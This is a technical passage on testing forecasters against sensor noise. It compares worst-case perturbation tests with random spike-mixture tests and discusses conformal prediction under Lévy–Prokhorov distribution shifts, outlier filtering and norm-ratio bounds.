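Spikes affect 2% of readings but account for 86% of the variance. The average fourth power is 0.98 × 0.1⁴/5 + 0.02 ≈ 0.0200, and dividing it by the squared variance, 0.0233², gives a kurtosis of about 37.

A tester therefore cannot replace the mixture with normal noise of the same variance, 0.0233. Such noise would produce a disturbance of 1 or more about once in 18 billion readings, whereas the mixture produces one in every 50. The high kurtosis also makes the noise level harder to measure. By the formula above, the standard deviation estimated from 1,000 readings has a relative standard error of about 9.5%, compared with 2.2% for normal noise.

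Although only 2% of readings have a spike, about 87% of windows of 100 readings contain at least one, since the chance of a window having none is 0.98^100, or about 13%. About 27% of windows contain exactly one spike, 27% contain two, 18% contain three and 14% contain four or more. A predictor with a long window therefore has to handle spikes routinely.

### The root-mean-square error of a linear predictor

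For a linear predictor with weights w_i, the disturbance shifts the output by w_1d_1 + … + w_nd_n. Squaring this sum gives terms w_i²d_i² and cross terms w_iw_jd_id_j. If the disturbances are independent with mean zero, every cross term averages to zero, which leaves

root-mean-square shift = σ·√(w_1² + … + w_n²).

This formula adds the squares of the weights, while the worst-case formula adds their absolute values. The difference matters most when a predictor spreads its weight over many readings. The last-value rule has a single weight of 1, so its root-mean-square error is σ ≈ 0.153. The mean has 100 weights of 0.01, whose squares add up to 0.01, so its error is σ√0.01, a tenth as large. The extrapolator has weights of 2 and −1, so its error is σ√5 ≈ 0.341.

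The table compares these results with the worst case at ε = 1. The last column gives the share of windows in which the error exceeds a tolerance of 0.5.

| Predictor | Worst-case error | Root-mean-square error | Errors above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1 | 0.153 | 2% of windows |
| Mean | 1 | 0.015 | practically none |
| Median | 1 | 0.010 | practically none |
| Two-point extrapolator | 3 | 0.341 | 4% of windows |

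All four predictors fail the worst-case test at a tolerance of 0.5, but they differ under the spike mixture. The last-value rule fails whenever the latest reading has a spike, and the extrapolator fails whenever either of the latest two does. The mean fails only if at least 45 of the 100 readings have spikes, nearly all in the same direction. An operator choosing among the four learns little from the worst-case result except that the extrapolator is the most sensitive.

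### Why the mean and the median change places

Without spikes, the mean is more accurate than the median. The ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.058, so the mean of 100 readings has a root-mean-square error of about 0.006. For a large number of readings n, the median's error is approximately 1/(2g√n), where g is the probability density of the disturbance at zero. The noise is uniform over an interval of length 0.2, so g is 5 and the median's error is about 0.010.

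Adding the spikes raises the mean's error to 0.015. The median's error stays at about 0.010, because the density at zero falls only from 5 to 4.9. A single spike of +1 raises the mean by 0.01. Its effect on the median depends only on which side of the middle the reading falls, so it moves the median by at most one place in the ordered list. Neighbouring readings near the middle are about 0.002 apart. If the spikes were of size 10 instead of 1, the mean's error would grow to 0.14 and the median's would not change.

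The order reverses once p exceeds about 0.7%, or two spikes in every three windows. Tukey found the same kind of reversal for estimates of spread, at a lower level of contamination. A tester who used only the ordinary noise would choose the mean, and one who used a worst-case test at ε = 1 would rate the two equally.

### Running the test

No formula gives a trained network's average-case error, so the tester has to estimate it by sampling. In each trial, the tester picks a held-out window at random, draws a disturbance from the mixture, runs the predictor and records a failure if the error exceeds the tolerance. If k of N trials fail, k/N estimates the failure rate. The estimate needs a confidence limit, because a predictor that fails in 10% of windows has a 12% chance of passing 20 trials in a row.

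Vuille and colleagues use a standard method for such limits, binomial-tail inversion. The upper limit is the rate q at which k or fewer failures in N trials would have probability β:

Σ C(N, j)·q^j·(1 − q)^(N−j) = β, summed over j from 0 to k.

With no failures, this reduces to (1 − q)^N = β, so q is about ln(1/β)/N. At 95% confidence, β = 0.05 and ln 20 ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/N. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can conclude at this confidence level that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For a predictor that makes one forecast an hour, a rate just below this limit would mean about 26 failures a year. A single failure in the trials raises the limit to about 4.7/N.

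The calculation assumes independent trials. If a tester corrupts one long recording and slides the window along it one reading at a time, the same spike appears in up to 100 successive windows. A recording that yields 10,000 windows holds only about 100 that do not overlap. Counting all 10,000 as independent would give a limit of 0.03%, when it should be closer to 3%.

The tester also has to fix N in advance. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look favourable will accept bad predictors too often. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, address this problem for robot controllers, whose safety margins they test while the robot moves. Their method keeps a running score that starts at 1. In their example, which tests against a failure rate of 10% or more, they multiply the score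 by 1.05 after each pass and by 0.55 after each failure. If the true rate is at least 10%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks it.

In this scheme, 62 passes in a row are enough to rule out a rate of 10%, compared with 29 for a test with a length fixed in advance. A failure sets the score back by about 12 passes. The method also allows larger multipliers. With the largest permitted multiplier, 29 passes again suffice, but a single failure reduces the score to zero and the test can never succeed. The milder version needs more trials but can continue after a failure.

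### Failures too rare for plain sampling

Plain sampling needs many trials when the tolerable failure rate is very low. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Multi-level splitting, which dates from 1951 work on particle transmission, divides the problem into easier parts. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a model's prediction stays correct under random disturbances. The first study to define it formally used multi-level splitting, according to *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

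For a predictor, the tester sets a series of rising error levels L_1 < L_2 < … < L_m, the last of which is the tolerance. The failure rate is then a product:

P(error > L_1) × P(error > L_2, given error > L_1) × … × P(error > L_m, given error > L_(m−1)).

The tester estimates the first factor by ordinary sampling and keeps the disturbances whose error exceeds L_1. The tester then makes small random changes to these disturbances that preserve the mixture's probabilities, and rejects any change that brings the error below L_1. The share of the resulting disturbances whose error exceeds L_2 estimates the second factor, and the process repeats. If six factors are each about 0.1, their product is about one in a million, but each estimate only involves an event that happens about one time in ten.

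The method's new disturbances resemble the ones that produced them, so they carry less information than independent draws, and the limit of 3/N does not apply. The method works best when errors rise gradually towards the tolerance. If a predictor fails only under one unusual arrangement of spikes, and similar arrangements cause little error, the search may discard the disturbances near the failure at an early level.

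### A stability study with rare outliers

In August 2026, Vuille and colleagues published an experiment in which a method that had to account for every sample failed because of rare outliers. They simulated a network whose members are meant to reach agreement while the links between them switch among three unknown layouts. In each trial, they started the system in a random state, ran it for one step under one of the three layouts and took a noisy measurement of the new state. They wanted to prove with 95% confidence that the system was stable, which requires an upper bound below 1 on its long-run growth rate.

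Two methods were compared. The direct method searches for the measure of state size that gives the smallest growth limit satisfied by every measured step. The indirect method uses half the data to estimate the three layouts and the other half to count how often the estimated model's prediction is off by more than 0.005. It then applies the binomial limit to that count and widens the stability bound accordingly.

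Both methods proved stability under normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The indirect method needed around 800 samples and the direct method around 2,200. Under the mixture noise described earlier, in which one sample in 250 is an outlier, the indirect method still proved stability, but the direct method produced no useful bound.

At that rate, 2,200 samples contain about nine outliers, and the direct method has to find a growth limit that covers all of them. In the indirect method, the fitting step discards the 5% of samples that fit worst. Each outlier in the other half of the data adds only one to the count of bad predictions, whatever its size.

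The researchers prepared only the indirect method for outliers, discarding 5% of samples in this experiment and 1% in the one without outliers, so the comparison favours it in that respect. They suggest that versions of the direct method that remove some samples may do better. The result counts against requiring every recorded sample to fit. It is a weaker argument against a worst-case test of a trained predictor, because the tester adds the disturbance and already knows the target, so no outlier can corrupt the evidence.

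In another experiment in the study, the noise had a hard limit of 0.1, and an earlier version of the direct method assumed that it always did the most harm possible. The limit was correct, but this assumption added a fixed amount to the growth bound that no quantity of data could remove, so the method never proved stability. Vuille and colleagues instead used the fact that a starting state and its opposite were equally likely in the experiment. Because of this symmetry, noise can hide a step that breaks the growth limit at most half the time. They could therefore drop the fixed amount and double the estimated share of steps that break the limit, and they proved stability with about 7,500 samples.

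### The assumed probability, size and independence

The main objection to the spike mixture is that the tester has to choose p, the spike size and the dependence between readings, and the result may change with these choices. A confidence limit covers only the error from taking a finite number of draws, so it does not remove this problem. Even a million failure-free trials with one mixture do not show how the predictor would perform under a different one.

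The failure rate can be very sensitive to p. Suppose a predictor fails when a window of 100 contains four or more spikes. It then fails in 1.8% of windows at p = 0.01, 14% at p = 0.02 and 57% at p = 0.04.

Testers can reduce this problem by grouping trials by number of spikes. They measure the failure rate for windows with no spikes, one spike, two spikes and so on, then average these rates, weighting each by the binomial probability of that number of spikes for a given p. The same trials give a curve of failure rate against p, and an operator can read off the failure rate once they know from the sensor's records how often spikes occur.

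Which predictor performs better can also depend on the chosen spike size. At p = 0.02, the median beats the mean only if spikes are larger than about 0.6. For zero-mean noise, Vuille and colleagues can bound the chance of a large disturbance from the variance, without knowing the full distribution: the probability that a disturbance exceeds W is at most σ²/W². In the running example, the chance of a disturbance larger than any W just below 1 is therefore at most about 2.3%, close to the true 2%. An engineer would still have to estimate the variance, which is difficult when the kurtosis is 37.

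For predictors that average, independence is the most important assumption. Suppose that 2% of readings still have spikes, but the spikes fill whole blocks of ten readings and share a sign within each block, as a loose connector might produce. The share of ten-block windows that contain a spike falls from 87% to 18%, but the mean's root-mean-square error triples from 0.015 to 0.045 because the spikes in a block no longer cancel. The median's error rises only to about 0.011.

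A weak correlation across the whole window has a similar effect. If the disturbances to any two readings, spikes included, have a correlation of 0.05, the mean's error rises from 0.015 to 0.037. A correlation that small would be hard to see in a short record. In the worst-case test, a shared offset makes the mean as bad as the last value. The independent mixture practically rules out such an offset, so the mean does well there partly because the disturbances are assumed to be independent.

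### Choosing the distribution by optimization

In reply to this objection, Wang and colleagues agree that the true distribution is seldom known and propose searching a family of distributions for the one under which the model does worst. Their measure, non-parametric probabilistic robustness, is the lowest probability of a correct prediction over that family. They prove that it is at most the probabilistic robustness under any one distribution in the family and at least the worst-case result.

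The tests used image classifiers, with an l-infinity limit of 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, one classifier had a robustness of 99.60% under uniform noise, 88.32% under the optimized distribution and 9.27% under a PGD search. For the same type of classifier on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, the figures were 99.17%, 60.16% and 2.76%. A classifier can therefore have high robustness under uniform noise even when another distribution within the same limit causes many more failures.

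The method assumes that every disturbance stays within the magnitude bound, so it doesn't cover uncapped spikes. Its distributions are mixtures of up to 12 normal components at low resolution, which the researchers then enlarge smoothly to the size of the image. This makes an isolated one-pixel spike hard to represent. In a supplementary experiment without the enlargement step, robustness fell from 89.72% to 84.10%, but the researchers left this version out of their main results because its training was unstable and required a lot of computation.

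Wang and colleagues describe the distribution as learned from data, but they adjust it to cause errors in the classifier under test rather than fit it to recorded noise. If the family of distributions is unrestricted, it includes one that always produces the most harmful disturbance, and the measure equals the worst case. The result therefore depends on which distributions the tester allows.

The main results also let the noise depend on both the image and its correct label. A sensor's noise may vary with the quantity it measures, but the sensor has no access to the correct label. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, robustness was about 89.7% when the noise depended on both and 95.15% when it depended on neither. The search may also miss the worst distribution. With independent noise, going from 7 components to 12 raised the reported robustness from 95.15% to 95.53%, although a larger family cannot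 raise the true minimum. The true minimum may therefore be lower than the reported figures.

A sensor tester could use the same idea with a simpler family. In the running example, suppose the tester allows any p up to 0.05 and any spike size up to 1, and leaves the ordinary noise unchanged. If the readings are independent, the mean's root-mean-square error is largest when both are at their maximum, where it is 0.023. If the tester also allows any dependence between readings, the worst case is a disturbance that all 100 readings share, and the error is 0.23.

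## The case for combining a small bound with a rare unrestricted part

A tester who does not know how spikes are distributed can still limit how far most windows may move and what share of windows may change without restriction. The two earlier tests look like limiting cases of this model. If the unrestricted share is zero, only the magnitude bound ε remains, as in the worst-case test. If it is positive, the model also allows rare large errors, but the tester does not have to choose their size or distribution. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) use this combination in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* to keep prediction intervals valid when live data differ from earlier data.

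### Pairing clean and disturbed cases

The approach uses a coupling to compare the distributions of clean and disturbed windows. A coupling pairs cases from one distribution with cases from the other, leaving none unpaired. Formally, it is a joint distribution of a clean window X and a disturbed window X̃ whose marginal distributions are the two original ones.

Suppose four clean readings are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and four disturbed readings are 1, 2, 3 and 4. One coupling pairs them in order, so every reading moves by 1. Another pairs the equal values and matches 0 with 4, so three readings stay the same and one moves by 4. The same data therefore fit both a small change to every reading and a large change to a quarter of them. A coupling describes how two collections differ and need not match what happened to any particular reading.

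### Three sets of distributions

Each set below contains every disturbed distribution that has at least one coupling with the clean distribution meeting the set's condition. The l-infinity norm measures the distance between windows. Both windows in a pair must have the same target, because the tester holds the target fixed.

| Set | Condition on the coupling |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein-infinity ball | every pair is at most ε apart |
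| Total-variation ball | at most a fraction ρ of pairs differ at all |
| Lévy–Prokhorov ball | at most a fraction ρ of pairs are more than ε apart |

In symbols, a distribution belongs to the Lévy–Prokhorov ball if

min P(‖X̃ − X‖∞ > ε) ≤ ρ,

where the minimum is over all couplings. The total-variation distance also has a definition without couplings, as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, relates this set to Huber's gross-error model.

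The first two sets handle mixed noise badly. In the running example, the total-variation distance between clean and disturbed readings is 1, its maximum, because ordinary noise changes almost every reading at least slightly. The Wasserstein-infinity distance is also 1, because a spike moves a reading by 1, and it would still be 1 if only one reading in a million had a spike. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ε = 0.1 covers this noise with a ρ of only 0.02, the share of readings with spikes.

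More familiar versions of the Wasserstein distance limit the average movement instead of the maximum. If the mean movement may be at most 0.1, every case may move by 0.1, or 1% of cases may move by 10. The tester therefore cannot set size and frequency separately. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a limit of this type with one on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. The Kullback–Leibler limit allows for error from the finite training sample, so it has a different purpose from ρ.

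### Where the two tests fit

Aolaritei and colleagues prove that the Lévy–Prokhorov ball contains exactly the distributions that the following recipe can produce:

The perturbed value X̃ equals X + N with probability at least 1 − ρ, where ‖N‖∞ ≤ ε. Otherwise, X̃ equals C, which may be anything.

They credit an earlier form of the result to *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022), which also separates bounded noise from corrupted samples. The small movement N, the replacement C and the choice of which windows to replace may all depend on X and on one another. Setting ρ = 0 gives the Wasserstein-infinity ball, and setting ε = 0 gives the total-variation ball.

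The worst-case test corresponds to ρ = 0. Liu and colleagues treat moving each window to the most harmful point within ε as turning the clean distribution into a disturbed one. The average error under the disturbed distribution equals the average of each window's worst-case error, and no other distribution in the Wasserstein-infinity ball gives a higher average. Every saturated perturbation belongs to this ball, and for a linear predictor the most harmful move can always be chosen to be a saturated perturbation.

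The capped spike mixture also fits in a ball with ε = 1 and ρ = 0. With ε = 0.1, a single disturbed reading fits if ρ = 0.02. The mixture is only one distribution in that ball, and it places spikes without regard to the weather. Another distribution in the ball raises every ordinary reading by 0.1 and puts spikes of 50 only in storms, when an operator most needs the forecast. A guarantee for the ball must cover both distributions, so it covers the worst case for both the small movements and the rare replacements.

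The unrestricted part affects which measures of error a tester can use. Under the mixture, the last-value rule has an average absolute error of 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.07. In the ball with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02, replacements of size S can raise the average to 0.098 + 0.02S, which grows without limit as S increases. But the failure rate at a tolerance of 0.5 is 2% under the mixture and at most 2% everywhere in the ball. An unrestricted part therefore suits guarantees about how often the error exceeds a limit, the kind conformal prediction gives.

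### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction puts an interval around the output of any trained predictor. The engineer sets aside a calibration set of n windows with known targets that the predictor did not train on, and computes a score for each window, usually the absolute error |f(x) − y|. For a target coverage of 90% and n = 999, the interval for a new window is f(x) ± q, where q is the 900th smallest score.

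The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it falls within the lowest 900 with a probability of at least 90%. This holds even if the predictor is inaccurate, but the intervals will then be wide.

This assumption is doubtful for sensor streams even without faults, because successive windows overlap and the seasons change. Aolaritei and colleagues leave sequential data to future work, so an engineer who applies their method to a stream needs another reason to treat its windows as exchangeable.

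### A higher quantile and an added margin

The correction depends on how fast a disturbance can change the scores. Let k be the most that the score can rise per unit of ε. For the absolute error of a linear predictor, k is the sum of the absolute weights, so it is 1 for the mean and 3 for the two-point extrapolator. Moving a window by at most ε raises its score by at most kε.

If the disturbed distribution lies in the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, Aolaritei and colleagues show that the quantile for a target level t need be no larger than

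(clean quantile at level t + ρ) + kε.

The margin kε covers the small movements, and the higher level covers the replaced windows. If 92% of clean scores lie below a threshold, replacements can push at most 2 percentage points of them above it, so at least 90% stay below. In terms of the scores alone, the correction is exact, because some distributions within the allowed shift come arbitrarily close to it.

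Suppose a temperature forecaster's clean errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The forecaster averages its readings, so k = 1, and each reading may shift by 0.3 °C. For a 90% target, the interval's half-width depends on ρ as follows.

| ρ | Quantile level | Clean quantile | With the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.64 °C | 1.94 °C |
| 0.02 | 92% | 1.75 °C | 2.05 °C |
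| 0.05 | 95% | 1.96 °C | 2.26 °C |
| 0.09 | 99% | 2.58 °C | 2.88 °C |
| 0.10 | 100% | no limit | no limit |

At ρ = 0.02, the engineer needs the 92% quantile plus the margin, and the rare part adds only 0.11 °C to the half-width. With 1,000 calibration scores, the finite-sample formula of Aolaritei and colleagues selects the 922nd smallest score rather than the ordinary method's 901st. At ρ = 0.10, replacements could affect all of the last 10 percentage points of the 90% target, and the only safe interval is infinitely wide.

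The same result gives a pass-or-fail test. If a prediction fails when its error exceeds a tolerance τ, the failure rate under any distribution in the ball is at most the share of clean errors above τ − kε, plus ρ. With τ = 2.05 °C, about 8% of the forecaster's clean errors exceed 1.75 °C, so the failure rate is at most about 10%. The tester needs only clean windows and justified values of k, ε and ρ, and doesn't have to simulate spikes.

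### Experiments on images

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with a target of 90%. A classifier's prediction set is a list of possible classes instead of an interval. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the true class. They added uniform noise between −u and +u to every pixel of the test images and replaced a fraction p of the labels with a neighbouring label. They set (p, u) to (0.01, 0.25), (0.025, 0.5) and (0.05, 1.0), with 30 random data splits for each setting.

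On ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as p and u grew, while the corrected sets kept the target coverage. A rival method based on the chi-square divergence also kept it, but that method needed tuning for each setting and produced considerably larger sets on MNIST.

The evidence applies only partly to sensor spikes. The rare part changed the labels without adding spikes to the inputs, and the small part was random noise instead of a search for the most harmful perturbation. The margin was also unproven, because the researchers set k = 2 by hand for all settings after finding that estimating k from the data gave too loose a bound. At u = 1 the margin was 2, which lowers the probability cut-off for including a class by a factor of about 7.4.

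A third dataset, iWildCam, consists of animal photographs from automatic cameras. It contains a natural shift because the test photographs came from a changed set of camera positions. The researchers varied the margin from 0 to 2 and ρ from 0 to 0.02. A curve of combinations reached 90%, with about 7 of the 182 possible classes in each prediction set. Several pairs therefore worked equally well, as in the example of the four readings. But choosing a pair this way requires labelled data from the new cameras, which an operator seldom has in advance.

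### An application to safe planning

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same corrections to a simulated vehicle that must pass two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. A predictor forecasts the obstacles' paths, and a planner keeps the vehicle out of a region around each forecast. Because traffic conditions change, a generative model supplies calibration scores for the conditions the vehicle currently observes. The corrections account for the difference between generated and real scores.

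The experiments compared four versions in ten environments with a 90% coverage target. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, the version with fixed calibration data had frequent safety violations, and the version with generated data but no correction also had some. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when coverage fell. The two versions with a correction reached the target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments.

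These experiments used only the Wasserstein-infinity distance, so they did not test the rare unrestricted part. One version set its limit using a formula for the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures root-mean-square movement. Such a limit implies a Lévy–Prokhorov limit, but does not by itself cap the largest movement. If the root-mean-square movement is at most r, at most 2% of cases can move by more than about 7r. Leaving 2% of cases unrestricted would therefore fit the formula's guarantee.

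The study's choice of score also matters for sensors. The score is the largest scaled forecasting error over all time steps, forecast horizons and obstacles in a run, so each run counts as one case, and one bad forecast is enough to give it a high score.

### A fraction of readings is not a fraction of windows

Each case for a predictor is a window, so ρ limits the fraction of windows that may change without restriction. Engineers usually know the fraction of bad readings instead. By the earlier binomial calculation, a spike rate of 2% per reading affects 87% of windows of 100 readings. If a single spike is enough to move the score beyond the margin, the engineer needs ρ = 0.87. But for a 90% target, the guarantee becomes empty at ρ = 0.10, which independent spikes reach at a rate of only about one in 950 readings.

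Arjovsky (2019) explains in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that generalizing to changed data is impossible without assumptions, but strong assumptions fail in practice and weak ones have no useful consequences. Allowing 87% of windows to change freely is realistic for such a sensor but too weak an assumption to be useful.

The guarantee still holds if most spikes stay within the margin. It depends on the share of windows whose score moves too far, which varies by predictor. The table uses the running example with ε = 0.1 and spikes of size 1.

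| Predictor | Margin | Windows beyond the margin | Quantile level for a 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | practically none | 90% |
| Median | 0.1 | practically none | 90% |
| Last value | 0.1 | 2% | 92% |
| Two-point extrapolator | 0.3 | 4% | 94% |
| Any predictor that one spike moves beyond the margin | any | 87% | none |

The last-value rule and the extrapolator depend on only one or two readings, so their figures hold however the spikes cluster. The figure for the mean is less reliable because it assumes that spikes are independent and no larger than 1. A single spike of 20 would move the mean by 0.2, and most windows would then exceed the margin. To fill in such a row for a trained network, the tester has to simulate spikes, which requires choosing a distribution for them. The unrestricted part was supposed to avoid that choice.

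### Filtering the readings first

One reply is to remove the spikes before they reach the predictor. *Conformal Prediction with Cellwise Outliers* (Peng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs in which a few entries have arbitrary wrong values. A detector flags suspicious entries in the new input, such as those more than three standard deviations from their mean, and a second procedure replaces them using the remaining entries or past averages. The method then masks the same positions in every calibration input, along with any that the detector flags there, and fills those in too. The calibration scores therefore reflect the accuracy lost by filling in values.

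One version of the method guarantees 90% coverage if the engineer sets it for 95%. All the guarantees require the detector to find every wrong entry. Peng and colleagues prove that if the detector misses even one, no finite interval width is enough for every model and every distribution. The theorem does not rule out a guarantee limited to a particular predictor, such as the median, which one spike barely changes.

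Lowering the detection threshold until it catches every bad reading also removes good ones. If a thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 4 °C, a 5 °C jump from the mean is only 1.25 standard deviations. A threshold low enough to catch it would flag about 21% of normally distributed readings. A detector that compares each reading with its neighbours would do better on a smooth signal, but it might also delete a real gust or pressure drop.

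Filtering and the Lévy–Prokhorov correction can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the spikes in the running example. Missed spikes then affect 0.02% of readings, and about 2% of windows still contain one. The engineer can calibrate on filtered clean windows, set ρ = 0.02 and use the 92% quantile, as long as the filled-in values keep the other scores within the margin. If the filter catches only 90% of spikes, 18% of windows still contain one, which is too many for a 90% target.

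### Limiting the altered readings in each window

Another reply is to change the set itself. The tester lets up to m readings in a spiked window change freely and holds the rest to ε, instead of leaving the whole window unrestricted. In the running example, 98.5% of windows contain five spikes or fewer. With m = 5, only the remaining 1.5% must be treated as unrestricted, so the engineer can use the 91.5% quantile.

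The drawback is a larger margin, which must cover the most harmful choice of five readings to spike. If no spike exceeds 1 and ε = 0.1, the mean needs a margin of (5 × 1 + 95 × 0.1)/100 = 0.145. The median needs only 0.1, however large the spikes are, because the other 95 readings keep the median within their range. The last-value rule needs 1 and the extrapolator needs 3.

A trained network has no such formula. There are about 75 million ways to choose five readings from 100, and the tester must also decide how to change them. Attacks that limit both the number and the size of changes can search these possibilities, but only a certificate can prove that the resulting margin is large enough.

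The limit on altered readings also counts the latest reading among the five in every window, although a spike hits it in only 2% of windows. The original correction, with ρ = 0.02 and a margin of 0.1, therefore gives a much narrower interval for the last-value rule.

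## Whether passing one test implies passing the other

If no spike exceeds ε, a predictor that passes the exact worst-case test also passes the spike-mixture test at the same tolerance. Passing the spike-mixture test does not imply passing the worst-case test, because random draws may almost never include the most harmful disturbances. If spikes can exceed ε, neither result implies the other.

### When the worst case covers the mixture

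In the capped version of the running example, every draw satisfies ‖d‖∞ ≤ 1. So if the exact worst-case error on a window at ε = 1 is at most τ, no mixture draw can push the error above τ, whatever the value of p. A single failing draw therefore proves that the predictor fails the worst-case test on that window.

Both tests must use the same windows and error measure. The worst-case error averaged over many windows is an upper limit on the average error under the mixture, but it does not limit the failure rate in the same way. An average of 0.4 could come from a worst-case error of 2 in a fifth of the windows and zero in the rest.

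In the uncapped version, the worst-case result does not apply to draws that contain a spike above ε. With ε = 0.1 and spikes of size 1, it applies only to the 13% of windows without a spike. The last-value rule has a worst-case error of 0.1 at this limit, so it passes at a tolerance of 0.5, but it fails in 2% of windows under the mixture. For a linear predictor with no clean error, the tester can rescale the result to a larger ε, because the worst-case error is proportional to ε. A neural network may behave quite differently just outside the cube, so the tester cannot infer its worst-case error at ε = 1 from its result at ε = 0.1.

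A worst-case search that finds no failure doesn't show that a predictor passes either test. For the earlier network with two ReLU units, the error is zero at both corners, and a gradient search starting at d = −0.3 also finds zero error. Yet with a tolerance of 0.05, about a quarter of mixture draws cause a failure, because the error equals d for small positive disturbances and ordinary noise exceeds +0.05 that often. A few random draws would find the failures this search missed. Passing the worst-case test implies passing the mixture test only if the exact maximum error, or a certified upper bound on it, is within the tolerance.

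In the other direction, a failure rate of exactly zero under the capped mixture would prove that a linear predictor passes the worst-case test, because every corner of the cube has a positive probability and the worst disturbance is at one of the corners. But each corner has a probability of only 10^−200, which sampling cannot distinguish from zero.

### Each test misses a difference that the other reveals

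The last value, the mean and the median all have an error of 1 under the worst saturated perturbation, but their root-mean-square errors under the mixture are about 0.153, 0.015 and 0.010. The worst-case test alone gives no reason to prefer the median to the last value, although the median's root-mean-square error is about 15 times smaller.

A linear predictor with a hundred weights of size 0.1, 55 positive and 45 negative, shows the opposite case. The weights add up to 1, so it returns c on a clean window, like the other predictors. Their squares also add up to 1, as they do for the last-value rule with its single weight of 1, so the two predictors have the same root-mean-square error under the mixture, 0.153. However, the worst-case error is 10 for the hundred-weight predictor and 1 for the last-value rule.

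Choosing by failure rate can even select the predictor with the larger worst-case error. At a tolerance of 0.5, the last-value rule fails in 2% of windows. The ±0.1 predictor has a worst-case error ten times as large, but a single spike moves it by only 0.1. It therefore fails only when several spikes push it the same way, which happens in about 0.2% of windows.

Whether that choice is a mistake depends on which disturbances the sensor can produce. If the positive weights belong to the latest 55 readings, the worst disturbance makes the first 45 readings 1 too low and the rest 1 too high. A faulty recalibration could cause something similar. If the signs of the weights alternate irregularly along the window, the worst disturbance has to change sign at the same points, which is harder to attribute to a fault.

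### The ratio of the two norms

For a linear predictor, let ‖w‖₁ be the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. With no clean error, the worst-case error is ε‖w‖₁, and under independent noise with mean zero the root-mean-square error is σ‖w‖₂. Dividing one by the other gives

worst-case error / root-mean-square error = (ε/σ) · (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂).

The factor ε/σ depends only on the disturbances and is 1/0.153, or about 6.6, in the running example. The norm ratio depends only on the predictor. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, use its well-known limits,

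‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖w‖₂.

The two norms satisfy ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √n‖w‖₂. The left inequality holds because squaring ‖w‖₁ gives the sum of the squared weights plus cross terms that cannot be negative. The right inequality holds because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so (‖w‖₁/n)² ≤ ‖w‖₂²/n. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 1 when only one weight is non-zero and √n when all weights have the same non-zero size.

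| Predictor | ‖w‖₁ | ‖w‖₂ | Norm ratio | Worst case divided by root-mean-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.6 |
| Two-point extrapolator | 3 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 8.8 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 66 |
| Hundred weights of ±0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 66 |

The squared norm ratio acts as an effective number of readings. It is 1 for the last value, 1.8 for the extrapolator and 100 for the mean. For the earlier recursive filter, which multiplies its previous output by 0.9, it is 19.

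With these limits, each test's result gives a weak bound on the other's. If a linear predictor's worst-case error is at most τ, its root-mean-square error is at most τσ/ε, or 0.153τ in the example. This holds even for spikes above ε, as long as the tester knows σ. Conversely, a root-mean-square error of s guarantees only that the worst-case error is at most about 66s. Guaranteeing a worst-case error of at most 0.5 this way would require a root-mean-square error below 0.008, which none of the four example predictors achieves.

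For most sets of weights, the ratio is nearer the upper limit. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that if the weights point in a random direction, the ratio approaches √(2/π)·√n, or about 0.8√n, as n grows. For 100 readings that is about 8. Ribeiro and Schön estimated the same factor of 0.8 in simulations of linear models with more inputs than training examples. A trained forecaster may well have a lower ratio, because the latest readings often matter most.

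When the clean error is not zero, the norms still give a close estimate. Ribeiro and Schön show that the mean squared error under the worst disturbance is between one and two times the sum of the clean mean squared error and ε²‖w‖₁².

### Why random signs rarely match the worst pattern

A tester who draws saturated perturbations at random is very unlikely to find the worst case. If all 100 weights are non-zero, each reading has one sign that increases the error. A random sign matches it with probability 1/2, and the signs are independent, so all 100 match with probability 2^−100, or about once in 1.3 × 10^30 draws. If the clean error is zero, the opposite pattern does equal harm, so the probability doubles to 2^−99.

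Random signs also rarely come close to the worst case for the mean. Reaching even half of the worst-case error requires at least 75 of the 100 signs to agree, which happens about once in 1.8 million draws. The typical error is 0.1, a tenth of the maximum. For the last-value rule, every random saturated perturbation is a worst case, because the output depends only on the last reading and either sign moves it by 1.

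Rare spikes also make the worst pattern harder to match because most readings barely change. In the running example, the draw could match that pattern only if 100 spikes occurred in one window.

### Theorems on random and adversarial noise

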